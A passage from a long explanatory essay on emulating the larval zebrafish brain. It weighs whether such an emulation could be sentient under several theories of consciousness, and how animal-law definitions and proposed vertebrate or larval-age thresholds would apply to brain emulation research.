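It is unclear whether this covers a larva. Birch names zebrafish as candidates without giving an age, but his formal proposal covers adult vertebrates and asks for more research on larval stages. He also says that a full emulation of the worm *C. elegans* would not be a candidate, because the worm itself is only an "investigation priority", an animal that needs more study first. If the larva is also only an investigation priority, then by the same reasoning its emulation would not be a candidate.

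Birch trusts an emulation's behaviour more than a chatbot's. A language model learns from human writing which descriptions of feelings people believe, so it can describe pain convincingly without feeling any. A neuron-by-neuron emulation has no such information, and Birch would take its behaviour at face value. That is reasonable only if the behaviour comes from the copied wiring. Modellers have to estimate many unknown synapse strengths, and if they adjust these until the virtual fish slows down in acid, the slowing shows only that the adjustment worked. Birch makes a similar point about a robotic patient, built to train doctors, that grimaces under pressure because engineers programmed it to.

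Much of the behavioural evidence on fish pain comes from experiments with painkillers such as morphine. A minimal emulation does not have to include neuromodulators or their receptors, and without them morphine would have nothing to act on. Such a model could reproduce a fish's response to the drug only if modellers added the drug's effects by hand.

### Could a program have what matters?

The main reason to think a program could feel is *functionalism*, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does and how its parts interact, not on what it is made of. *Computational* functionalists add that the relevant interactions are computations, so a computer running the right ones would be conscious.

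A well-known argument that it would starts with surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and no single replacement seems likely to affect consciousness, so the finished silicon brain is presumably conscious too. Seth reviews the objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Ned Block thinks the argument assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on living material, it would change as that material was replaced. Rosa Cao doubts that such devices are possible. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unworkable number of points, even in a simulation. This is a serious problem for a human brain, but it is less clear that it is one for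 a larval zebrafish brain, which has a volume of 0.08 cubic millimetres.

Functionalists also have to decide which functions count. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, start from their own earlier definition, under which two internal states x and y are the same if

b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible sequence of inputs w

where b_x(w) is the system's output after it starts in state x and receives w. Under this definition, a virtual fish that looked up every tail beat in a gigantic table would have the same functional states as one that worked like a brain, provided both always responded identically. Kanai and Ma now consider this inadequate for consciousness. They would also compare what happens inside the two systems when someone interferes with their parts, for instance by switching off the same neurons in a larva and in its model.

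If consciousness depends only on this internal organisation, any machine that physically has it is conscious too, even if people call the machine a simulation. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulated brain must identify what it lacks. They do not claim that any existing computer qualifies as conscious.

### What might be missing

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with integrated information, the information that a system's parts generate together beyond what they generate separately. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defended the theory in *Consciousness* (2014), hold that consciousness is absent from heaps of sand, groups of people and feed-forward networks, in which signals never loop back. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that IIT is not a functionalist theory, because it makes consciousness depend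 on the physical parts that do the integrating.

Under IIT, consciousness therefore depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. In a larva's brain, neurons physically excite and inhibit one another. In an ordinary computer that simulates them, processors fetch numbers from memory, update them and write them back, so the brain's feedback loops exist in the software but not in the circuits. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), such a computer would probably divide into many small parts instead of forming one causal whole, and would remain unconscious however closely it simulated neural activity. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch take the same view of even a flawless simulation of a human brain.

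But IIT does not require living cells. Under the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical circuits had nearly the same causal structure as a natural brain. Two machines could therefore run the same emulated larva and behave identically, even if only one was conscious. Since their behaviour could not show which one, the judgement would depend entirely on IIT, which is intensely controversial.

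Seth's answer is *biological naturalism*, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though some may not be. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. A simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if the real thing is a computation, and nobody has shown that consciousness is one. Seth objects that anyone who replies that virtual water would feel wet to a virtual fish is assuming the fish can feel.

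His positive argument links good and bad feelings to the brain's work of keeping the body in the condition it needs to survive. That work continues inside each neuron, which constantly maintains and rebuilds itself. Some spikes may help protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A program can reproduce the timing of those spikes without having a living cell to protect.

Seth's argument suggests why feeling might be closely tied to life in animals, but it doesn't show that a machine must be alive to feel. He acknowledges that he could be "wrong altogether", and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

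### Three virtual fish

The table applies these views to three kinds of model. IIT, Seth, and Kanai and Ma address consciousness in general, so even if their views imply that a model is conscious, they don't settle whether its experiences feel good or bad.

| View | Activity forecaster | Behaving virtual fish | Full emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's principle | does not apply | does not apply | treat it like the larva |
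| Birch's condition | not met | not met | met if the larva is a candidate and the model behaves like it |
| Computational functionalism | very unlikely to be conscious | unlikely | conscious if the larva is and the model copies the right computations |
| IIT | not conscious | not conscious | not conscious, but might be on brain-like hardware |
| Biological naturalism | not conscious | not conscious | not conscious |

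Current forecasting models have no serious claim to sentience under any of these views. Lueckmann and colleagues describe the first ZAPBench models as "black box" systems that put accuracy ahead of biological plausibility. But Birch's discussion of language models suggests a reason to look inside a much better forecasting model. Training can give a network abilities that nobody designed, and the most efficient way to mimic a brain's output might be to recreate some of its processes.

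The virtual fish that learned to give up when swimming was futile has a body and pursues a reward, but it inherits no claim to sentience from the larva because none of its network comes from a fish. It could still have its own claim. Birch argues that simulated animals would be sentience candidates if they evolved to tend their wounds, avoid places where they had been hurt and trade one need against another, without copying this from real animals. The virtual fish also learned its behaviour through reward, not imitation, but giving up is not among the signs Birch lists. simZFish does copy a real circuit, but only the one larvae use to hold their position when the scene drifts.

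The views disagree only about a full emulation, and even a functionalist would need to know how much of the fish it included. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their minimal standard for engineering and explicitly set aside questions of consciousness. A model could meet that standard without any glial cells, although astrocytes, which are glial cells, are part of the mechanism that makes a larva give up. If giving up feels bad to the larva, a minimal emulation might lack the process responsible for that feeling.

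### What could a model learn about pain from a visual recording?

The ZAPBench session used only visual stimuli, so a forecasting model trained on it has no examples of a larval brain responding to injury, and no input through which anyone could injure it. The model could learn the brain activity that accompanied 15 minutes of futile swimming, but nobody knows whether the fish found the swimming unpleasant.

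The team held the fish's head still for about two hours, which may have distressed it throughout. A forecaster would probably not capture that either, because the data give each cell's brightness as ΔF/F, the change relative to a baseline from the surrounding six minutes. If stress made a cell glow 30% more brightly for the entire session, the baseline would also rise by 30%, and ΔF/F would not change.

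A model built from the same fish's wiring diagram, however, includes the neurons that respond to harm, whether or not they were active during the recording. Someone could activate those neurons in the model and so send it a signal that the real fish never received in the experiment. Training only on harmless scenes would therefore do little to prevent pain in a wiring-based model, if such a model can feel pain at all.

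The recording would also do little to show how strongly those neurons should act. A modeller who set their activity too low might get no response to harm, while setting it too high might leave the model permanently in a state that a real larva enters only when injured. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's similar worry that flawed early scans of humans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after.

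### Combining the two uncertainties

The chance that an emulation inherits sentience from a larva is the product of two probabilities:

P(inherited sentience) = P(larva is sentient) × P(model is sentient, if the larva is)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the larva a 20% chance of being sentient, and a full emulation a 30% chance if the larva is. The emulation's chance is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Birch's definition of a sentience candidate contains no percentage, so the calculation cannot settle whether 6% is too high to ignore. The number of emulations also matters. Birch warns that experimenting on sentient emulations without limit could cause an "explosion of suffering".

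The second probability depends on why someone thinks the larva is sentient. Seth describes a proposal by Nick Lane that the physical basis of feeling lies in the voltages that living cells, even bacteria, maintain across their membranes. Anyone persuaded by Lane should think the larva more likely to be sentient and its emulation less likely to be. But if feeling comes from a pattern of connections in the midbrain, and a program can reproduce what matters about that pattern, evidence that larvae are sentient would also strengthen the emulation's claim.

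## Would a vertebrate line in a sentience rule stop emulation at the fish?

A rule that restricted emulations of whole vertebrate brains would probably stop emulation at the larval zebrafish, but no law or published proposal on artificial sentience appears to treat brain emulations differently according to whether the source animal has a backbone. The vertebrate line comes from animal law, which protects living animals and does not cover models of their brains. To apply it to software, lawmakers would have to decide which models count as vertebrate and whether the age of the source animal matters.

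### What existing rules on artificial sentience do

The nearest published proposal is Sandberg's principle of analogy, under which researchers would treat an emulated animal as they would the real one. It has no cut-off at vertebrates, so an emulated fly would get whatever consideration a living fly deserves. The principle covers how people should treat emulations, not whether they may build them.

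American state legislatures have mostly tried to settle the question by declaring that machines are not sentient. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine have introduced bills or passed laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved another by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and as of June bills were pending in five more states. None of them provides for a review if the science changes and, as the article describes them, none restricts building a sentient system.

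Such a law could still affect an emulated fish. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and its definition of AI refers to software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including learning. Real larvae learn in simple ways, and a good enough emulation would too. If a court decided that this learning was humanlike, the emulation could be legally nonsentient in Ohio even if biologists had concluded that the fish was sentient.

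### Where the vertebrate line comes from

Animal law already contains several vertebrate lines that lawmakers could adopt. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers "live non-human vertebrate animals", including "independently feeding larval forms", and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. According to a European Parliament summary, cephalopods are included because there is scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress. The Directive regulates procedures, meaning scientific or educational uses of an animal that may hurt or harm it at least as much as a properly inserted needle.

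In the UK, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and any living cephalopod. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* added the cephalopods. A fish larva gains protection when it "becomes capable of independent feeding". Ministers can change that stage by order, and can add other invertebrates. They could not use this power to add software, because the Act defines an invertebrate as a kind of animal.

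The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 defines "animal" more widely. According to the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026), the definition covers cephalopods, decapods (the group that includes crabs and lobsters), and all vertebrates other than humans. The Act sets no life stage, so on its face even a newly hatched zebrafish counts. The Act created the Committee to help Parliament hold the government to account for how its policies consider animal welfare, but it does not license or forbid experiments.

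The Committee wants all animal law to use the 2022 definition. It expects this to add decapods to the 1986 Act, but does not discuss whether the age limit for larvae would remain.

The US Public Health Service's policy for research it conducts or funds defines an animal as "any live, vertebrate animal" used or intended for research, training or testing. *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish* (2026), written for the National Institutes of Health's own laboratories, explains that the office overseeing the policy counts fish as animals once they hatch, which zebrafish do at about three days.

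| Law or policy | Invertebrates covered | When a fish begins to count |
|---|---|---|
| EU, animal experiments | cephalopods | when it feeds independently |
| UK, animal experiments | cephalopods | when it can feed independently |
| UK, sentience in government policy | cephalopods and decapods | no stage given |
| US, Public Health Service research | none | at hatching |

None of these definitions includes the worm or the fruit fly, so a line copied from any of them would not cover emulations of either. That could change in the UK, where ministers can add invertebrates to the 2022 Act by regulation. The Animal Sentience Committee notes growing discussion of whether some insects and arachnids are sentient. If ministers added insects, a rule that used the Act's definition as amended would stop emulation at the fly instead of the fish.

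### Do these laws reach software?

None of the four definitions covers an emulated fish. Three include the word "live" or "living". The 2022 Act doesn't, but it defines a vertebrate as an animal in the subphylum Vertebrata, and a computer program is not an animal.

Under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, an animal counts as alive, and so can be protected, until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. Mapping a larva's whole brain destroys it, so the source animal is no longer protected by the time a model exists. The Act also regulates only procedures applied to a protected animal, which excludes running a program.

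European law encourages scientists to use software in place of animals. The European Union's Directive requires member states to ensure that researchers use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020) includes a form on which researchers report whether a project has helped to develop replacements for animals, and the form's examples include *in silico* (computer-based) techniques. A good emulation of a larva could be such a replacement. A vertebrate line for emulations would therefore restrict something that animal law promotes, and lawmakers would have to decide which aim should take priority.

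Animal law does govern how modellers get their data. Under the Directive, recording from an awake larva that is old enough to be covered counts as a procedure if it may cause distress above the legal threshold. Killing an animal solely for its tissues does not count as a procedure, although the rules on breeding, care and humane killing still apply. A team that only mapped a brain's wiring might therefore need less permission than one that recorded the brain's activity first.

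Copying the EU or UK definition directly would also leave an odd gap, because both exclude humans, whom other laws protect. A rule on emulations with the same exclusion would restrict a model of a zebrafish brain but permit a model of a human one. A sensible vertebrate line would have to include humans explicitly.

### The independent-feeding threshold

Independent feeding is an indirect sign that a larva might be able to suffer. The blog post *Becoming Legal Animals* traces this reasoning to a 2005 report by an expert panel for the European Food Safety Authority. The panel had little direct evidence about what larvae experience, and it assumed that pain evolved to teach animals not to repeat mistakes. An animal that finds its own food and avoids predators would benefit from such lessons, so it may already have the brain circuits that produce pain.

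The argument is a reasonable basis for caution but weak evidence of feeling, because learning to avoid harm does not require feeling. The threshold is also practical because inspectors can apply it without agreeing on which brain structures matter. An experienced laboratory vet quoted in the post doubted that a fish feels much different on day five than on day four.

The Directive is usually read as covering zebrafish from 120 hours after fertilisation. This reading owes much to *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments*, in which Strähle and colleagues found that national and regional authorities interpreted the Directive's wording very differently. The researchers considered gut and swim bladder development, food intake, swimming ability and remaining yolk. By 120 hours, most of these criteria were met and most larvae could actively hunt for the first time. The researchers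 concluded that experiments should be regulated from that point.

The European Commission adopted the same age for official statistics, which count zebrafish kept at about 28°C from five days after fertilisation. Its decision places independent feeding at the stage when the gut is open from end to end and the fish "would normally take food", so a larva counts even if nobody has fed it. Because the decision covers reporting, not when researchers need permission, it doesn't contradict Norecopa's *Legislation on fish research*, which notes that neither EU nor Norwegian law defines the protected stage more exactly. Norecopa describes 120 hours as common practice. The UK government's *Use of Standard Genetically Altered Animal Protocols* (2022) also uses five days for fish raised at 28°C, but applicants whose fish start feeding at another age must give details.

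Temperature matters because zebrafish develop more slowly in cooler water. An older formula estimates how long a fish at T °C takes to reach the stage that it would reach in h hours at 28.5°C:

hours at T = h / (0.055T − 0.57)

At 26°C, a fish would need 120 / 0.86, or about 139.5 hours, to reach the usual threshold. Miller, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature-dependence of early development of zebrafish*, raised embryos at 26°C and 28°C to test this effect. By 119 hours, the cooler group was about 19.8 hours behind in using up its yolk, somewhat more than the formula predicts. They argue that a fixed limit of 120 hours, as in German regulations, doesn't fully account for temperature. But they measured yolk rather than feeding, so the age at which the cooler fish could have fed themselves is still an estimate.

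Even the evidence behind the usual 120-hour threshold has caused confusion. *Dataset on temperature dependency of zebrafish early development* cites Strähle and colleagues as finding that most of the criteria are not met at 120 hours, but their abstract supports the opposite reading. The dataset paper also reports that Germany's environment ministry considered larvae under 120 hours too young to feel the effects of experiments, a much stronger claim than that they are too young to feed.

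American researchers disagree about a different starting point. *Hatching Fish* (2016) explains that US officials based their three-day rule on a comparison with hatching chickens, whereas zebrafish researchers had traditionally used seven days. NIH cautions that a newly hatched zebrafish is not developmentally similar to a newborn mammal. In its guidelines, revised in August 2026, it also states that the circuits needed for the unpleasant experience of pain have not yet developed at seven days.

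That last statement goes beyond the evidence. The works NIH cites for it mostly concern forebrain growth, learning and social behaviour. They support the statement if pain in fish depends on forebrain circuits that mature later, but not if the midbrain is enough. But NIH counts larvae as animals several days before it thinks they can feel pain, which shows that a legal threshold need not match anyone's estimate of when feeling begins.

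### Testing the four mapped fish

Researchers have imaged the whole brains of four larvae in enough detail to map at least some of their wiring. The table compares the ages of these larvae with four possible thresholds.

| Source animal | Age | From hatching (72 hours) | Usual EU and UK reading (120 hours) | Estimate for fish raised at 26°C (139.5 hours) | Older US custom (7 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
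| Svara and colleagues' fish | 5 dpf (120 hours) | counts | borderline | too young | too young |
| Hildebrand and colleagues' fish | 5.5 dpf (132 hours) | counts | counts | too young | too young |
| Fish Fire&Wire | 6 dpf (144 hours) | counts | counts | counts | too young |
| Fish1 | 7 dpf (168 hours) | counts | counts | counts | borderline |

Fish Fire&Wire is the most important case because it is the most likely source for a first emulation. It is a day past the usual threshold, and would still be about four and a half hours past it if the fish had been raised at 26°C. Of the thresholds in the table, only the seven-day custom would exempt it.

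The five-day-old fish is much harder to classify. An age of "5 dpf" can be rounded by several hours, so the fish might have died slightly before or after 120 hours. The formula also gives a threshold of nearly 124 hours at 28°C, the temperature British and EU officials use for their five-day limit. A legal dispute over a model of this fish could therefore depend on what time of day the egg was fertilised.

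### Four ways to write the line

A vertebrate line for emulations could take at least four forms, and the choice affects existing models as well as future ones.

| Rule | What it would restrict | Would it stop at the fish? |
|---|---|---|
| Data rule | any model built from vertebrate brain data | it would stop much fish modelling long before an emulation |
| Whole-brain rule | emulations of whole vertebrate brains | yes, at the first model to meet the chosen standard |
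| Larval exemption | either of the above, except models of larvae too young to feed themselves | yes for Fish Fire&Wire, but not for a younger larva |
| Sentience rule | vertebrate models that someone judges capable of sentience | only if the judge finds that the fish model qualifies |

#### The data rule

A data rule would cover existing models, including the ZAPBench forecasting models, the eye-movement model and simZFish, although none of them is a serious candidate for sentience. It would also cover a model of a tiny piece of mouse cortex.

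Lawmakers would also have to define "built from." The virtual fish that learned to give up has no connections taken from a real brain, but its designers did compare it with recordings of larvae. If the rule covered only data used to build or train a model, that fish would be exempt. If it also covered data used for testing, researchers could bring an unrestricted model under the rule by checking it against a real animal, which would discourage the comparisons needed to tell an emulation from an imitation.

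#### The whole-brain rule

A whole-brain rule would not cover today's fish models and would most likely apply first to a larval zebrafish. The timing would depend on how the rule defined an emulation. A model could meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal standard within months of a finished wiring map, but Schons's stricter definition would take much longer to meet. Until then, the rule would permit quite detailed models of the whole brain.

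Any numerical threshold would also be easy to avoid. If the larva has 140,000 neurons, a model with 125,000 of them includes 89%, so a rule that applied only at 90% or above would not cover it. The missing cells might make little difference to whether the model could feel anything, especially if its designers left out cells that only process vision. A rule could instead cover any model that includes the brain regions most often linked to feeling, but lawmakers would then have to choose between theories that place feeling in the forebrain and those that place it in the midbrain.

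#### The larval exemption

If the exemption ended at 120 hours, a data rule and a whole-brain rule would both still cover models based on Fish Fire&Wire. But a team could avoid both rules by mapping a four-day-old larva. Larvae can swim and escape from sudden sounds at about that age, so the result could be an unrestricted emulation of a behaving vertebrate. An exemption that ended at hatching would close most of this gap, while one that lasted until day seven would also exempt models based on Fish Fire&Wire.

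It is also unclear how to define age for a program, which has no yolk to use up and no gut to open. If the rule used the age of the source animal, an emulation of a four-day-old larva could run and learn for a year and still count as four days old. If it used the model's abilities, developers could keep a model exempt by leaving out the circuits for hunting, even if they kept the circuits that respond to injury.

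The European Union's Directive covers a live animal used before the protected stage if researchers let it live beyond that stage and it is then likely to suffer because of what they did. Ramos and colleagues give a biological reason for such a provision: poor conditions early in a fish's life can affect it as an adult. A rule on emulations could likewise cover a model of a young larva once its developers let it mature or learn beyond the exempt stage.

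Some models, such as simZFish, also combine data from several fish. If a model used data from fish both younger and older than 120 hours, the exemption would need to specify which fish's age counted. Using the oldest fish's age would be more cautious, because otherwise a developer could exempt a model by adding a little data from a younger fish.

#### The sentience rule

A sentience rule might not stop emulation at the fish. A regulator who shared Seth's view that only living things can be conscious would approve any emulation, including one of a human. One who applied Birch's condition would first have to decide whether real larvae are sentience candidates, which Birch leaves unclear. One who relied on NIH's statement would conclude that none of the four mapped fish could feel pain, but that would not fully settle whether they were sentient, because sentience covers more than pain.

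The standard of proof matters as much as the choice of theory. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an emulation had a 6% chance of inheriting sentience from the larva. A rule that applied only when sentience was more likely than not would permit that emulation, but one that applied whenever sentience was a realistic possibility might forbid it.

A state that declared all AI nonsentient might be unable to enforce a sentience rule. According to The Regulatory Review, Missouri's bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law. If emulations counted as AI, a Missouri rule against sentient models would not apply to them unless it overrode that declaration.

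Somebody would also have to make the judgement and revise it as evidence came in. The Animal Sentience Committee has called for a clear process for reviewing evidence of sentience in animals so that laws can keep up, and a similar body could assess emulations. But if experts examined each model anyway, restricting the rule to vertebrates would mainly exempt emulated flies and worms, however strong the evidence that they could suffer.

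## What would a vertebrate line block, and is it well placed?

A rule limited to emulations of whole vertebrate brains would stop no project that exists today. It would hinder future research, because the larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which neuroscientists can compare wiring with activity across the whole brain. A rule against any model built from vertebrate brain data would stop most current fish modelling, although there is no serious case that any of those models is sentient. Both rules would allow an emulated fruit fly, which is the hardest feature of a vertebrate line to defend.

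### Which projects would each rule stop?

The table treats each rule as an outright ban. The last column shows whether a project would avoid the ban if the rule exempted models of larvae younger than 120 hours, the usual European threshold for protection.

| Project | Data rule | Whole-brain rule | Sentience rule | Would a larval exemption help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and mapping a fish's brain | allowed | allowed | allowed | not needed |
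| Forecasting activity (ZAPBench) | blocked | allowed | allowed | no, the fish was six days old |
| Partial circuits, such as the hindbrain model | blocked | allowed | almost certainly allowed | no, that fish was seven days old |
| simZFish | blocked | allowed | almost certainly allowed | depends on the ages of the source fish |
| Virtual fish that learned to give up | blocked only if test data count | allowed | probably allowed | depends on the ages of the test fish |
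| Full emulation from Fish Fire&Wire | blocked | blocked | depends on the judge | no, the fish was six days old |
| Full emulation of an adult *Danionella* | blocked | blocked | depends on the judge | no, the fish would be an adult |

All the rules allow data collection, since they restrict models and leave experiments on living fish to animal law. But a data rule would remove much of the reason for collecting the data. The goals Janelia lists for Fish Fire&Wire include mechanistic models of activity across the brain and new ways of predicting activity from anatomy. Under a data rule, laboratories could still look at the map, but they could not build those models or develop those methods of prediction.

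Read literally, a data rule would also cover software that nobody considers a model of a brain. The network that found the cells in the ZAPBench recording was trained on neurons that people had outlined in images of a fish, so it is also a model built from vertebrate brain data. To exclude such software, lawmakers would have to limit the rule to models of neural activity.

Even then it would block useful work on small circuits. In September 2026 a team led by Columbia University published a wiring map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain and used it to study how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped with the map, describe the result as the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far. A piece of hindbrain is unlikely to be sentient under any theory that requires a forebrain or a midbrain.

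A larval exemption that ended at 120 hours would exempt none of the projects in the table. No larval exemption, however long, could cover an emulation of an adult *Danionella*, and Janelia is now moving towards work on that fish.

### A fish that stays transparent

*Danionella* is a genus of tiny fish. Neuroscientists prefer the species *Danionella cerebrum*, which biologists identified as separate only in 2021. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, it has see-through skin and lacks the top part of the skull, so a microscope can film the brain of an adult. The Einstein Foundation's description of a laboratory developing the fish for neuroscience adds that it communicates by sound and that researchers can already edit its genes.

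In June 2026 Janelia announced two new projects, whole-brain imaging of *Danionella* and an AI tool for proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reports that the campus will close two programmes and phase out work on rodents. Six to eight rodent laboratories have about three years to finish. Janelia will keep its fly and larval zebrafish programmes as test beds for the new technology, and says it is too early to know whether it will phase those out too.

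NPR reports that Janelia plans to map every connection in the fish's brain and expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. Erin O'Shea, president of the institute that funds Janelia, says the adult fish's brain has about 650,000 neurons. Hamilton (2026), in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish*, puts the number at about three times a fruit fly's, which would be closer to 420,000.

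On O'Shea's figure, mapping *Danionella* at $100 per neuron would cost $65 million. Proofreading each neuron for half an hour would take about 160 proofreader-years, compared with the 35 that Janelia has budgeted for the zebrafish larva. Better software could considerably reduce both the cost and the proofreading time, but an emulation of *Danionella* is still likely to come well after one of the zebrafish larva.

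It would also have a stronger claim to sentience, because its source animal would be an adult. The main experiments on fish pain used trout, goldfish and zebrafish, so applying their results to *Danionella* means assuming that fish are broadly alike in this respect. That assumption is fairly safe for nociception but less certain for anything beyond nociception.

A whole-brain rule would not interfere with Janelia's plans for some time. Its stated aim is to understand how a brain controls behaviour, which need not involve emulating it. O'Shea told NPR she would be "ecstatic" to understand a single complex behaviour, such as schooling, within ten years. Some neuroscientists expect less, including Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington, who told McMurray the fish was a "niche topic of uncertain value". A data rule would affect the project much sooner, because nobody could use Janelia's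 recordings to build a model.

### From structure to function

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would first collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, flies and larval zebrafish. They would use these data to learn which biological details an emulation needs and how to infer what a neuron does from what it looks like. They would try to emulate a mammal only after that.

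The strategy follows from a difference between mapping a brain's wiring and recording its activity. A laboratory can take years to map preserved tissue, but it can record activity only while the animal is alive. Mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain is therefore expensive but feasible, while recording every neuron in a mouse may never be feasible.

Suppose sᵢ stands for everything an anatomist can measure about neuron i, such as its shape, its synapses and the molecules in them. Let fᵢ stand for its function, such as how readily it fires and how strongly it drives its neighbours. In a small transparent animal, researchers can measure the structure and estimate the function from recordings and experiments, then look for a rule F such that

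fᵢ ≈ F(sᵢ)

In a mouse, researchers would measure sᵢ for every neuron and use F to infer the functions they could not record. This works only if roughly the same rule F holds in both species, so it matters whether the small animal is a vertebrate.

Researchers also have both kinds of data for part of the mouse brain. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre. The data are excellent for studying how mouse cortex works, but they cover only about 0.1% of the animal's neurons. Many of the axons in the block also come from cells outside it, so a modeller cannot trace their signals to the source. The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can check a rule against nearly every part of the brain at once.

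If the vertebrate line is a data rule, it would end the vertebrate part of this strategy, because F is itself a model built from brain data. A whole-brain rule would still let researchers look for F and test it on individual cells and circuits, but it would forbid the last step, putting all the neurons together to see whether the model behaves like the fish. That step matters because a version of F that is nearly right for each cell could still give the wrong result for the whole brain, as small errors build up from neuron to neuron.

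A team could partly get around this by simulating a third of the brain and supplying the rest of its input from recordings of the real fish, then repeating this with another third. Errors could not spread through the whole model, but the team would learn which regions the rule handles badly. The available recordings are too slow to supply input spike by spike, so the method would at first work only for slow changes in activity.

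Zanichelli and colleagues also want validated emulations of small animals to guide and justify the large investments that emulating a mammal would need. A vertebrate line would forbid emulating mammals too, so anyone who supports the line because they oppose emulating mice may regard this loss as a benefit. They would also give up a working emulation of a vertebrate brain in which scientists could examine every cell during perception or learning. The direct medical loss would be small, at least at first. Zanichelli and colleagues say larval zebrafish emulation has minimal clinical or industrial use, and its value lies mostly in showing whether the approach works for vertebrates at all.

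### What flies could supply instead

If a vertebrate line blocked emulation of the zebrafish, much of the effort would probably move to the fly, which is in several respects the better animal to emulate. The mapping of its wiring is further along. Januszewski and Jain describe the newest map, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord and has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The adult fly also changes much less than a growing zebrafish larva. One team cut and resealed a window in a fly's shell and imaged the same brain repeatedly for up to 50 days.

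Experimenters can also intervene more easily in flies, using genetic tools to switch a single type of neuron on or off, which is the most direct way to test a model's causal claims. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their fly model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and that 91% were right. The model had one fitted number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. Shiu's team set it so that strong input from sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

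That is an impressive result for such a simple rule. It suggests that wiring, along with which cells excite and which inhibit, can explain a good deal. But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, in which signals travel from the senses to the muscles by fairly direct routes. Moods, sleep and long-term learning may depend more on the neuromodulators that the model leaves out.

Knowing the fly's wiring could also make a complete set of causal measurements possible. A brain of 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of cells, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them are connected by synapses, which leaves roughly 2 million pairs to measure. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and experiments on the worm cast doubt on that. Researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, measured the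 effects on 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often did not travel as the wiring predicted, because of chemicals released outside synapses.

Researchers cannot yet record a fly's whole brain cell by cell. The fly's shell is only partly transparent, and a network of air-filled breathing tubes runs through the brain and scatters light. One team removed the tubes surgically and scanned the whole brain 28 times a second, but each image point was about 10 micrometres deep. The brain's cell bodies are mostly 2 to 6 micrometres across, so each point could blur several cells together.

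A fly's cell bodies lie mainly in the outer layer of its brain, so a microscope might record nearly all of them without imaging deep tissue. If someone made this work and then mapped the same fly's brain, the fish would lose much of its advantage for studying how structure relates to function.

It would not lose all of it, because a fly's brain differs from a vertebrate's in layout and in some of its chemistry. The fly model treats neurons that release glutamate as inhibitory, but glutamate is the main excitatory chemical in vertebrates. A modeller who applied that part of the rule to a mouse would get the sign of most excitatory synapses wrong. This error is well known and easy to avoid, but there may be others that nobody would notice without a vertebrate to test.

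### What happens to living fish

A good emulation could spare some living fish. Schrafft writes that the virtual fish that learned to give up has furthered discussion of "digital twins", artificial animals that might replace real ones in research. That model is poorly suited to this because its brain is not based on a fish's. Experimenters who changed one of its artificial neurons would learn nothing reliable about the corresponding cell in a larva. An emulation would be more useful because its parts correspond to the animal's.

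An emulation would use up fish before it saved any. The designers of simZFish had to return to living larvae when their model failed an unfamiliar test, and an emulation would need many such checks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that building and checking one takes 200 fish beyond those already used, and that it then saves 10 fish in every later study. Laboratories would have to run 20 studies to make up for the fish used. Zebrafish are so common in laboratories that a reliable model could pass that point quickly.

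A ban would therefore risk prolonging experiments on animals. It would also protect an emulation more strictly than the larva it copies, even though the emulation's inherited claim to sentience can never be stronger than the larva's own. Scientists in Europe may experiment on a four-day-old larva without the permission that the Directive requires for older fish, and on a six-day-old larva once they have that permission. A law that licensed harmful experiments on the animal but banned harmless ones on its copy would need some justification other than the chance that the animal or the copy can suffer.

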